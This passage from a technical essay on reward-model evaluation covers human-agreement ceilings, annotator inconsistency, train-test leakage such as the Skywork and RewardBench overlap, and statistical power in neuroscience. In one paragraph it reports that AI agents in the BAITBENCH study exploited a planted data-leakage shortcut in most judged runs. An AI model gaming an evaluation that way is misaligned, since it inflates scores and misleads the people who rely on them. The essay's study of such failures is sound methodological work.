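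*A* is also only an estimate. If the developer measured it on 200 pairs (an invented number), the true agreement could plausibly be between 64% and 76%, and the top of the range could be between 76% and 86%.

### Reading a score against the ceiling

Simulations published in 2022 showed that a model can exceed the agreement rate, as Inoshita notes. People still often treat that rate as the ceiling, which was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016).

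Two papers reported almost the same rate of agreement between people but set the highest possible score at opposite ends of the range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports, and the paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound. In *TripScore* (2025), annotators judging travel plans chose among three labels and agreed 71.7% of the time. That paper assumes equal noise on every item and derives a ceiling of 83.9%.

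The choice affects what one concludes about a model. The rubric generator for research reports reached 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But with an agreement rate of 71.4%, the ceiling could be as high as 82.7%, in which case the generator could still gain 17 percentage points.

A score clearly above the top of the range is a reason to look for mistakes. Inoshita treats it as a warning sign of leaked labels, an underestimated ceiling, or a mismatch between the methods used to calculate the ceiling and to score the model. Under this rule, nobody may conclude from such a score that the model is superhuman.

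Filtering pairs can easily create such a mismatch. Suppose the developer in the 78% example had kept only pairs on which two annotators agreed. The ceiling against the agreed label would then lie between 78.6% and 95.2%, so comparing the score with the original range would be meaningless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 72.8% accuracy for a model that predicts whether users like responses that draw on their personal information. The test used only the 291 pairs on which users had called one response "much better". The paper discloses this, but someone quoting the 72.8% alone would overstate how well the model predicts ordinary choices.

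A model can also beat the usual agreement rate legitimately. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes classifiers of brain-wave recordings that did so because a single team had labelled the dataset and the models could learn that team's habits. Such a score supports a claim about that team, not about specialists in general.

Equalling the human agreement rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that rate can be low. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders on texts from 14 studies, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the seven studies where people agreed more, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, agreement between people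 averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The paper concludes that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree among themselves.

These averages do not show that the models err where people do. Suppose every pair splits 81.6 to 18.4. A typical person then takes the minority side on 18.4% of pairs and agrees with another person 70% of the time. A model that takes the minority side on a fixed 18.4% of pairs, such as all the medical questions, also scores 70%. If people's minority choices are scattered, a vote among several people will mostly cancel them, but asking the model repeatedly will still give the wrong answer to every medical question.

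### What "matches human judgment" can mean

| What the model should predict | Labels the test needs | What limits the score |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choices | That person's own, with some repeats | How consistently the person chooses |
| A random person's choices | One per pair, from the population in the claim | Disagreement between people |
| The majority's choice | Several per pair | Pairs with close votes |
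| Experts' choices | Labels from those experts | Disagreement between experts |
| An LLM's labels | The LLM's output | How consistently the LLM chooses |
| The correct answer | A check, such as running the code | Errors in the check |

A majority vote is usually easier to predict than one person's choice, because voting cancels some of the noise. If five annotators voted on each pair in the 78% example, the highest possible score against their majority vote would be between 70% and 95%. Close votes are common. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points to four preference datasets in which a substantial fraction of pairs received split votes, and notes that standard training reduces those votes to a single majority label.

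A judge can appear to match human judgment better when it is compared with a majority than with individuals. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an LLM judge scored 168 images. After correcting for chance, the judge's agreement with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, while the people's agreement with one another averaged 0.53. The judge's agreement with the majority of the four was 0.73, higher than the agreement between any two people. Calling the judge better than a human because 0.73 is higher than 0.53 would be misleading, since a person also agrees better with a group than with another individual.

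The ceiling on agreement with a majority vote is easy to miscalculate. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated designs. The researchers report a ceiling of 74.1%, described as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the size of the majority by five, so each designer's own vote is included in the majority it is compared with. By this formula, five people flipping coins would score 68.8% on average.

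The vote counts in TASTE imply that two designers agreed on only 57.6% of pairs. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach against one designer's label is therefore between 57.6% and 69.5%, and against a majority of five it could be as high as 83%. Zhu and colleagues call any accuracy above 78% suspect and probably the result of leakage. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a score of 80% would not prove that something had gone wrong.

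TASTE also shows why a claim about experts needs experts' labels. The existing scoring model HPSv2.1 was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but it agreed with the designers' majority on 54.3% of pairs, barely better than guessing.

LLM labels are cheap, and a reward model can match them well because LLMs tend to agree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of preference pairs, and LLMs with each other on more than 90%. As a made-up example, suppose a reward model matches 90% of an LLM's labels, and those labels match 80% of people's choices. The reward model's agreement with people could then be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of its disagreements with the LLM fall on pairs where the LLM also disagrees with people.

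Preference and correctness can also differ. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues built a benchmark, PPE, that tests them separately. The preference test uses 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The correctness test uses 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check. The reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the third-best average on correctness, but on hard prompts it agreed with only 59% of the votes, near the bottom of the ranking.

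One might hope that a good score on one benchmark would at least predict a good score on another. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared reward models on seven benchmarks and called the correlations weak. Their published scores allow a check on two of them, the PPE votes and RewardBench 2:

| Reward models included | Correlation between the two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 24 earlier Bradley–Terry models | 0.04 |
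| The same models without QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.31 |
| The 24 models and eight new Skywork models | 0.48 |

The correlation is near zero, but almost entirely because of one model. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for the best RewardBench 2 score of the 24 models and has the worst score on the votes. The other 23 all score between 57% and 64% on the votes, which leaves little variation to correlate, and many of the models are closely related. The correlation is better described as weak to moderate than as absent, but even 0.48 is too low for a RewardBench 2 score to replace a test against people's votes.

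The best Skywork model matched 79.8% of the PPE votes. By the ceiling formula, a model can score that high only if two voters would agree on at least 68% of such pairs, so their agreement is worth measuring.

### Is there a stable preference to match?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled preference for a model to match. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or differ in what they take a word like "helpful" to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should find out whether labels record preferences before arguing about how to combine them.

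Their evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same annotator had rated two nearly identical items, and in 136 of these (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, an annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

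Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the text was identical, and classified 57% as "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real preference. Because they had already selected these cases for being inconsistent, the figure doesn't estimate how many labels in general reflect no real preference. Ratings may also be a poor guide to pairwise choices, because someone's use of a 100-point scale can drift while their ranking of two responses stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choices between clearly better and worse responses probably do reflect stable preferences.

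*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides more relevant evidence from a retest of pairwise choices. Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counts as a change, so the baseline for guessing is not 50%. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points, but the higher consistency for "much better" choices supports the concession about clear differences.

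In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty annotators chose between two responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and they missed 91% of these swaps. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This is good evidence against relying on annotators' explanations. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because Wu did not ask people to choose again, and someone can have a real preference and still fail to notice a swap. The annotators also agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is more relevant to the ceiling.

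One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that instability is just noise, which averages out, and some evidence supports this. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the rate at which annotators' comparisons did not conflict from 0.63 to 0.75, so part of the noise is avoidable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the overall preferences in each half. The reliability was above 0.96, so a group's preferences can be stable even if individual labels are not. Wu found that reversing a random 10% of training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

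But averaging helps only if the errors are unrelated to the content. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps, and this nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned. Reversing the same number of clear-cut labels did much less damage. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection with their harm ratings, in which less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing these annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues say they do not know whether it would produce a better reward model.

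Another reply is that the inconsistent annotators were careless. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) model a careless annotator as someone who judges properly some of the time and otherwise flips a coin. Suppose everyone would prefer the same response in every pair, but each annotator pays attention only 63% of the time (an invented figure). Two annotators would then agree on 70% of pairs, the same rate as in the 78% example. The agreement rate alone therefore can't distinguish carelessness from differences in taste.

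Asking people to judge the same items twice can help separate carelessness from differences in taste. Careless annotators would agree with their own earlier answers only 70% of the time, whereas people with firm but different tastes would almost always repeat themselves. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in all but one dataset, which suggests that some disagreement between people persists.

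On this evidence, a reward model can have a real preference to match when one response is clearly better, or when the target is a group's overall preference. When an individual finds two responses close in quality, their label may be a poor guide to what they would choose three days later.

### A procedure for stating and checking the claim

1. Write the claim as a sentence that names the people, the prompts and the target. For the 78% example: "On prompts like these, the model prefers the response that a random annotator from our pool prefers 78% of the time."
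2. Draw a random sample of the test pairs and have a second annotator from the same pool label them under the same instructions. Do not borrow an agreement rate from other material. In the study of research reports, experts agreed much better on law than on the arts.
3. Calculate the range for the ceiling. If the score falls inside it, collect about ten labels per pair on a smaller sample to see whether the disagreement is spread out or concentrated. Three or four labels leave too much to the method of estimation: with 3.4 per text, Inoshita obtained a lowest possible error of anywhere from 26% to 39%.
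4. Use different annotators for estimating the ceiling and for scoring the model. Inoshita splits the annotators of each item into two groups for this purpose, so that the ceiling does not fit the noise in the test labels.
5. Ask some annotators to judge the same pairs again after a few days, with their first answers hidden.
6. Report how many pairs you excluded and why, and give the accuracy separately for one-sided and close votes, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. A model that often fails on pairs where ten people agree does not match human judgment, whatever its average.

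## Keeping test data out of training

A score below the agreement ceiling can still be too high, because the model's training may have included part of the test data. Leakage is any route by which information about the test data reaches the model before the test. The classifier of suicidal thoughts had a leak, and Verstynen and Kording found no predictive power left once they removed it.

Leakage is common. In a 2023 survey, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 329 papers with leaks across 17 fields that use machine learning. They sorted the leaks into eight types, including having no separate test set, selecting features on training and test data together, duplicated data, and test data that depend on the training data in some other way. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux judged that ten of 57 brain-imaging prediction studies may have leaked information by compressing everyone's data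 before splitting it into training and test sets. Neither count measures how much the leaks raised the scores.

### Five leaks in brain scans

In 2024, a team of neuroimaging researchers measured the damage leaks cause by adding them on purpose. They tried to predict age, attention problems, and performance on matrix reasoning, a test with visual puzzles, from brain scans of children and young adults. The scans came from four large American datasets: the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study (almost 8,000 participants), the Healthy Brain Network (about 1,200), the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort (about 1,100) and the Human Connectome Project Development dataset (about 600).

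The researchers divided each brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 connections per person. In the clean analysis, they used five-fold cross-validation and kept relatives in the same fold. In each round, they used only the four training folds to select the 5% of connections that best tracked the trait and to fit a linear model. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values.

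They then introduced one leak at a time. The table shows the results for the Human Connectome Project dataset. The first row gives the correlation without leakage, and the rows below give the change from each leak.

| Leak | What the researchers did | Age | Matrix reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean analysis | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Feature selection | Chose the connections using everyone | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
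| Repeated people | Added duplicates of 20% of participants | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Family | Let relatives fall on both sides of the split | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Site correction | Adjusted for scanning site using everyone | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Covariate regression | Adjusted for head motion, sex and age using everyone | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The clean model could not predict attention problems at all, but using everyone's data to choose the connections produced a moderate correlation of 0.48. The other three datasets showed a similar pattern.

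Feature selection and duplicated participants probably mattered most because both let the test participants' scores influence training. The researchers used the attention scores of people they would later test to find the connections that track attention problems. A duplicated participant puts both a scan and a score into the training set, so the model only has to recognise the scan. The two adjustments use the test participants' scans and background details but not their scores, so they have no obvious way of pushing predictions towards the right answer.

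Relatives are an intermediate case. They have similar brains and similar scores, but most participants had no relative in the data. When the researchers analyzed only 563 pairs of twins from the largest dataset, ignoring family ties raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two traits.

Leaks also did the most harm when the signal in the scans was weakest. Age left a strong signal, which the model detected with or without a leak.

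To study sample size, the researchers drew random samples of 100 to 400 people. In samples of 100 from the largest dataset, family leakage changed the correlation for matrix reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25, depending on the sample and the split. In samples of 400, the change was between −0.12 and +0.13. A leak in a small dataset is therefore dangerous partly because its effect is unpredictable. Repeating the split ten times and taking the median shrank most of these swings, but feature selection still raised the correlation by 0.17 to 0.67 in samples of 400. In the full dataset of almost 8,000 people, feature selection inflated the correlation less than in the smaller datasets. The researchers think this is because, with thousands of people, roughly the same connections rank highest whoever is included.

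The larger datasets behind reward models should reduce the effect of a leak through selection, but they don't protect against duplicates. The researchers warn that neural networks are probably more vulnerable than their linear models, because they can memorise data.

### How test pairs reach a reward model

The simplest way for test data to leak into training is through shared prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built their first reward models in *Skywork-Reward* partly from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, where most prompts come with several refusals and several compliant answers, so one prompt can yield many pairs. Suppose a developer has four pairs for every prompt and moves a random 20% of all pairs into the test set. For a given test pair, the other three pairs with the same prompt all land in the test set only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so about 99% of test pairs share a prompt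 with the training set.

A model trained on one pair about the South African president may have learned that "Ramaphosa" is the right answer. It can then get other pairs about the same question right without having learned anything else about what people prefer. If the pairs share responses, the test is easier still, because a model that has learned to score A above B and B above C will score A above C.

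In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built an artificial version of this leak. Each data point belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is the sum of a part that depends on the features, an offset specific to that entity, and noise. A model trained on data from an entity can learn its offset, but that offset doesn't help predict values for new entities. In a second task, the training data contains near-copies of the test points. AI agents working on these and a third task exploited the planted shortcut in 57% of judged runs. On the first two tasks, the typical prediction error rose on hidden data without the shortcut, by 1.005 in runs the judges had flagged and by 0.012 in other runs. The judges had seen these increases, so the differences don't independently confirm their verdicts, but they show how much worse a model can perform on fresh data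 when a leak has inflated its score.

Paraphrased prompts can leak test data into training just as near-copies do. So can responses that appear in more than one dataset, which happens easily because developers draw on the same public sources. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark built from two of these sources, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Both are also part of Preference 700K, a popular training collection that was used to train FsfairX, one of the reward models tested on MRMBench. This overlap is a good reason to check whether FsfairX was trained on the test items, though it doesn't prove that it was.

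Training and test data can also legitimately share a source. In their later work on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena had the highest score (69.4%) on the PPE votes, which come from the same site. It may have learned what that site's voters like, which is fair if the claim is about those voters. But if some of the votes appear in both datasets, part of the score comes from memorization.

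Leaked test data is hardest to find when it enters through the language model from which a reward model is trained. That model's training text may include benchmark items, and the reward model's developer usually has no access to that text.

### Labels from a relative of the judge

Information about the test can leak into training even when the two datasets share no text, because language models now write and label much of the training data and also judge many of the tests. In the first Skywork dataset, another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled about 73% of the 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 labelled another 10%, and people labelled the remaining 17%. If a model related to the training labeller also labels the test data, a reward model can score well by learning the preferences that the two labellers share.

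In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in language models trained on other models' answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. They compared these "students" in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, using the three original models (the "teachers") as judges.

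Let W(i, i) be the share of comparisons that student *i* wins when its own teacher judges, and W(i, j) the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges. The student's advantage is

(W(i, i) − M) / M, where M is the mean of W(i, i) and W(i, j)

The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' advantages. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, the score is 20%.

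With Mistral 7B as the student, the average score over the two benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student gave similar results. The bias is therefore real, but it doesn't appear with every pair of judges. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar tastes, in which case neither would favour its own student over the other's. The score compares the judges with each other, not with people, so it can't show which judge was closer to human opinion.

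The bias shrank as the judge and the source of the training data became less closely related:

| Source of the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different generation | 2.8% |

All of these figures come from the pair with the largest bias among the Mistral students, so they probably overstate the typical effect.

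One experiment comes closer to how reward models learn. The students trained on the teacher's choices between two answers instead of copying its answers, and the score fell to 5.2%. That suggests labels leak less than text does. But the effect could be larger in a reward model, whose only task is to reproduce labels, and Li and colleagues did not test one.

Asking the judge whether it recognises its student's answers does not help, because judges shown one response at a time were right only 41% to 53% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart, however, was right 82% of the time. Much of the bias seems to come from style and formatting. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. But in a separate test against human labels, paraphrasing had no effect,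 and the only large improvement came from correcting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples.

Such relationships are easy to find in published results. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 rated the responses in the benchmark RMB, and people checked the quality. GPT-4o helped label the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2, whose best version scored 89.3% on RMB. Nobody has measured how much of that score, if any, comes from using related models for both tasks.

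### The overlap between Skywork and RewardBench

In 2024, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked first on the original RewardBench, a public benchmark with 2,985 test items. Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, then found that its prompts overlapped with Skywork's training data. He posted the evidence on GitHub under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

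His script compared only the prompts, and counted two as a match if they shared an n-gram (a run of *n* consecutive words) of at least seven words. On this test, 673 of the RewardBench prompts, or 23%, had a match in the training data. Of these, 530 were maths and coding prompts.

The overlap looks accidental. Most of it came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and letting it write both the user's message and the answer. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, which the model then reproduced. If so, the prompts passed from the benchmark to Llama, and then through its synthetic data to a reward model. He also noted that some of the benchmark's prompts had come from popular training sets.

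Skywork removed the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra, which cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, from 5,402 to 445. But the number of RewardBench prompts with at least one match fell only from 673 to 460, because one remaining copy is enough to count as a match. The number of matched RewardBench prompts is what matters for a test score, and it was still 15% of the benchmark.

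Cleaning should have lowered the scores if the overlap had inflated them, but the retrained 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the 27-billion model from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues guessed that many of the removed pairs had conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. Their later results on seven benchmarks cast doubt on that guess, since the smaller model's average was a point lower after cleaning and the larger model's was 0.7 points higher. Changes this small and inconsistent may be noise from retraining.

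Most likely, the prompts leaked but the answers mostly did not. Llama had written new responses to the Magpie prompts, and ArmoRM had labelled them, so the training data need not have contained the benchmark's response pairs or their labels. Leaks without answers also had little effect in the brain-scan experiments. Results from Preference 700K support this explanation. It matched even more of the benchmark's prompts (800), yet the models that Liu and colleagues trained on it scored only 86.9% and 88.1%.

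For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people instead of reusing old ones. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The new items are also harder, so the drop does not measure the earlier leakage.

### The five-letter test

Skywork-Reward-V2 followed in July 2025. Its best model, an experimental version called "40M", beat all earlier reward models on seven benchmarks. Zhilin Wang found this suspicious, partly because Skywork had not released the training data. He could not search it for duplicates, so in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) he tested the model's behaviour instead.

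Wang used 154 multiple-choice items from the benchmark JudgeBench. Each prompt ends with an instruction to write the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The instruction probably exists to help software extract the answer, and it doesn't affect which response is correct. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the responses, then retested five Skywork models.

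| Reward model (all about 8 billion parameters) | Original | Without the five letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama, 40M version | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama, before cleaning | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama, after cleaning | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The 40M version lost a net 21 items, while its siblings lost seven to nine. It also fell below the ordinary V2 Llama model, although the difference of 3.2 points is only five items. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the 40M version depended more on the wording of these prompts than its siblings did. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the nine-point gap between the two V2 Llama models is between six and ten points, depending on how many items changed in each direction, which Wang does not report.

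The test does not show how the dependence arose. The training data could have included the benchmark items themselves or other prompts with the same instruction. Wang also suggested that Skywork may have selected public data that happened to suit the benchmarks. All five models lost accuracy, including the two from 2024, so part of the drop probably reflects a general sensitivity to altered text. A problem with 154 items of one benchmark would not explain the gains on the other six. Wang wrote that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data.

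He considered the base model as another possible source of contamination, since Llama 3.1 did much better than Qwen3 after what he described as training on the same preference data. Two of the gaps he gives, 13.4 points on the benchmark RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, match the 40M version, which had extra data. For the models trained on the same data, the gaps in published scores are 10.2 and 6.6 points. Llama may also just be a better starting point. Contamination of the base model can't by itself explain the five-letter result, because three of the siblings start from the same Llama model.

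Skywork does not appear to have replied to Wang directly. The closest thing to a reply is the March 2026 revision of the paper that Liu and colleagues had first published in July 2025. It describes three checks:

1. The team removed exact duplicates across all sources.
2. It removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms.
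3. It searched again for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, this time in the responses as well, and had a language model review the matches. None of the new matches turned out to be real contamination.

These checks are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Wang's suspicion. The sentence with the five-letter instruction is 15 words long, so the second check should have caught any training prompt containing it word for word. Either the filter missed some examples, the model learned the behavior from reworded prompts or from the responses, or the test measures something other than contamination. Releasing the data would settle much of this.

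The revision also reports that the ordinary V2 Llama model agreed with people on 81.2% of an internal test set. That is useful evidence for the ordinary model, but the comparison does not include the 40M version.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) lists overfitting to fixed, public test sets as one of three weaknesses in current benchmarks. Double dipping can cause this overfitting even when no test text has leaked into the training data. Wang recommended keeping test sets private and labeling leaderboard entries to show whether the developer has released its training data. He pointed out that developers who publish their data invite scrutiny that more secretive rivals avoid.

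### What to hold out

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on the claim being tested. A random split of pairs supports only a claim about how the reward model does on more pairs of the same kind, for prompts that were in its training data.

| The claim covers | Keep on one side of the split |
|---|---|
| New responses to familiar prompts | Every pair that contains a given response |
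| New prompts | Every pair with a given prompt or a near-copy of it |
| New subjects, such as law | Everything on that subject |
| Responses from new language models | Everything a given language model wrote |
| New people | Every label from a given annotator |

A claim can need several of these at once. The 78% example is about new prompts, so all four pairs for a prompt must stay together, either in the training data or in the test data. If the claim were also about new people, the test data would have to come from new annotators too.

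A developer can make and check the split as follows:

1. Link any two pairs that share a prompt, a response or a source conversation. Add links for near-copies, then assign each linked group as a whole to training or to testing. Do this before selecting data, tuning or training anything.
2. Compare the test set with every training source, including synthetic data and the data behind any reward model used for labelling. Start with exact matches, after removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation.
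3. Search for shared n-grams in both prompts and responses. Count how many test items have a match, not just how many training items.
4. Search for similar meaning. Software can turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and find the closest training examples for every test item. Have a person or a language model read the closest ones.
5. For multiple-choice items, compare the questions separately from the options.
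6. Record who or what labelled each dataset. If a language model labelled the training data, use people for the test labels, or at least a language model from another family.
7. Where the base model's training text is secret, write new test prompts after its release and keep them private. Deleting irrelevant phrases, as Wang did, is a useful extra check.
8. Report the accuracy on matched and unmatched items separately.

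The fourth and fifth steps are included because n-gram matching misses many overlaps. "Who is the South African president?" has only six words, so a search for seven-word runs cannot flag it, even if the training set contains an exact copy. Matching also misses paraphrases and translations. Wang adds that shuffling the answer options, or writing "a." instead of "A)", can hide a multiple-choice question. Stock phrases, meanwhile, cause false matches, so a raw count of matches can overstate contamination as well as understate it.

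### The 78% example with a leak

Suppose these checks show that 15% of the developer's 2,000 test pairs had leaked into training, and that the model got 92% of those pairs right (both figures are invented). The accuracy on the clean pairs is

(0.78 − 0.15 × 0.92) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.642 / 0.85 ≈ 0.755

The model got 276 of the 300 leaked pairs right and 1,284 (75.5%) of the other 1,700. The leaked pairs had raised its score by about 2.5 points.

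The leak may not account for all of that, because the leaked pairs may have been easier. To find out, the developer could retrain the model without the matching data and test it on the same 300 pairs. If the retrained model got 80% of them right (also invented) and did as well as before on the rest, its accuracy on the full test set would be 76.2%, and the leak would account for only 1.8 points of the original score.

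An incomplete search has the opposite effect. If another 300 pairs had leaked as paraphrases that the checks missed, and the model got 92% of those right too, its accuracy on the 1,400 pairs that were actually clean would be 72%.

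## How many comparisons and how many people are enough

Even without a leak, a test score is only an estimate, because other prompts and other annotators would have produced a different score. How far off it could be depends on the size and makeup of the sample. Neuroscientists argued about this for more than a decade, because small samples had led them to miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they found.

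### Low power in neuroscience

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if the effect exists. Researchers usually regard 80% as adequate. In 2013, Katherine Button and colleagues estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies covered by 49 meta-analyses published in 2011. They treated the pooled effect in each meta-analysis as the true effect and calculated how often a study of typical size would detect it. The median power was 21%. Jarrett (2013) reports in *Serious power failure threatens the entire field of neuroscience* that it was 8% for 461 studies of brain volume in mental illness.

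Most of the 49 meta-analyses covered genetics or treatments, not brain scans. Marcus Munafò, who led the work, called this "the main limitation and a fair criticism" in an interview for *Neuroscience Cannae Do It Cap'n, It Doesn't Have the Power* (Yong, 2013). *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) later calculated the power of each of the 730 studies separately. The overall median hardly changed, at 23%, but field medians ranged from 11% in genetics to 50% in psychology. The 65 imaging studies had a median of 32%. A single figure for all of neuroscience is therefore misleading, although 32% is still poor.

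A larger survey, *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017), covered 1,192 articles in cognitive neuroscience and assumed effect sizes instead of taking them from meta-analyses. Median power was 11% for effects that psychologists conventionally call small, 40% for medium effects and 70% for large ones.

### Why small studies report high accuracies

Low statistical power exaggerates results when researchers publish only significant ones. Suppose a decoder's true accuracy is 60%, and many research groups each test it on 30 people. To beat guessing at p < 0.05, a group needs at least 20 correct predictions, or 67%. About 29% of the groups will reach that threshold, and their average accuracy will be about 71%. If only these groups publish, the literature will overstate the decoder's accuracy by 11 points, even though every group ran an honest test.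 With 300 people per group, the threshold falls to 55%, nearly every group reaches it, and the published average is about 60%.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far cross-validated accuracy can stray from the truth. He simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%, estimated its accuracy by cross-validation on small samples, and compared each estimate with the accuracy on 10,000 new data points. Together with earlier results on real brain scans, this gave the following rough margins, which about one estimate in ten will miss:

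| Sample size | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 300 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

The median sample size in the 642 studies he collected was 89. With 100 observations, coin tosses would give a margin of error of ±7 percentage points, and the margin for cross-validation is wider because the classifier also changes with the training data. Researchers often estimate the margin from how much accuracy varies between cross-validation folds, which makes it too narrow because the classifiers tested on different folds share most of their training data.

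A competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans showed the same problem in real data. The organisers scored every entry on two test sets, of 30 and 28 people, and an entry's two scores often differed by as much as 15 points.

The choice of method also matters more when the sample is small. Varoquaux took one person's scans from an experiment on faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that a decoder could beat 50% only by chance. He then ran almost 50 standard versions of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores stayed between 44% and 52%. With only four sessions, some reached 71%. A researcher who tried several versions on the smaller dataset could easily have found a publishable result that was due to chance.

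In most of the reviews Varoquaux examined, studies with larger samples reported lower accuracy, as expected if journals were filtering out small studies that got low accuracy by chance. Larger samples also tend to be more varied, which could make prediction harder. Varoquaux doubted that this variation fully explained the lower accuracy, and cited a study of autism in which pooling data from several sites improved prediction.

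### Thousands of people or a few hundred

Brain-wide association studies relate differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) examined how many people such studies need, using three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. Using carefully cleaned data from 3,928 children, they correlated measures of brain structure and connectivity with 41 traits and background measures. The median correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in new data was 0.16.

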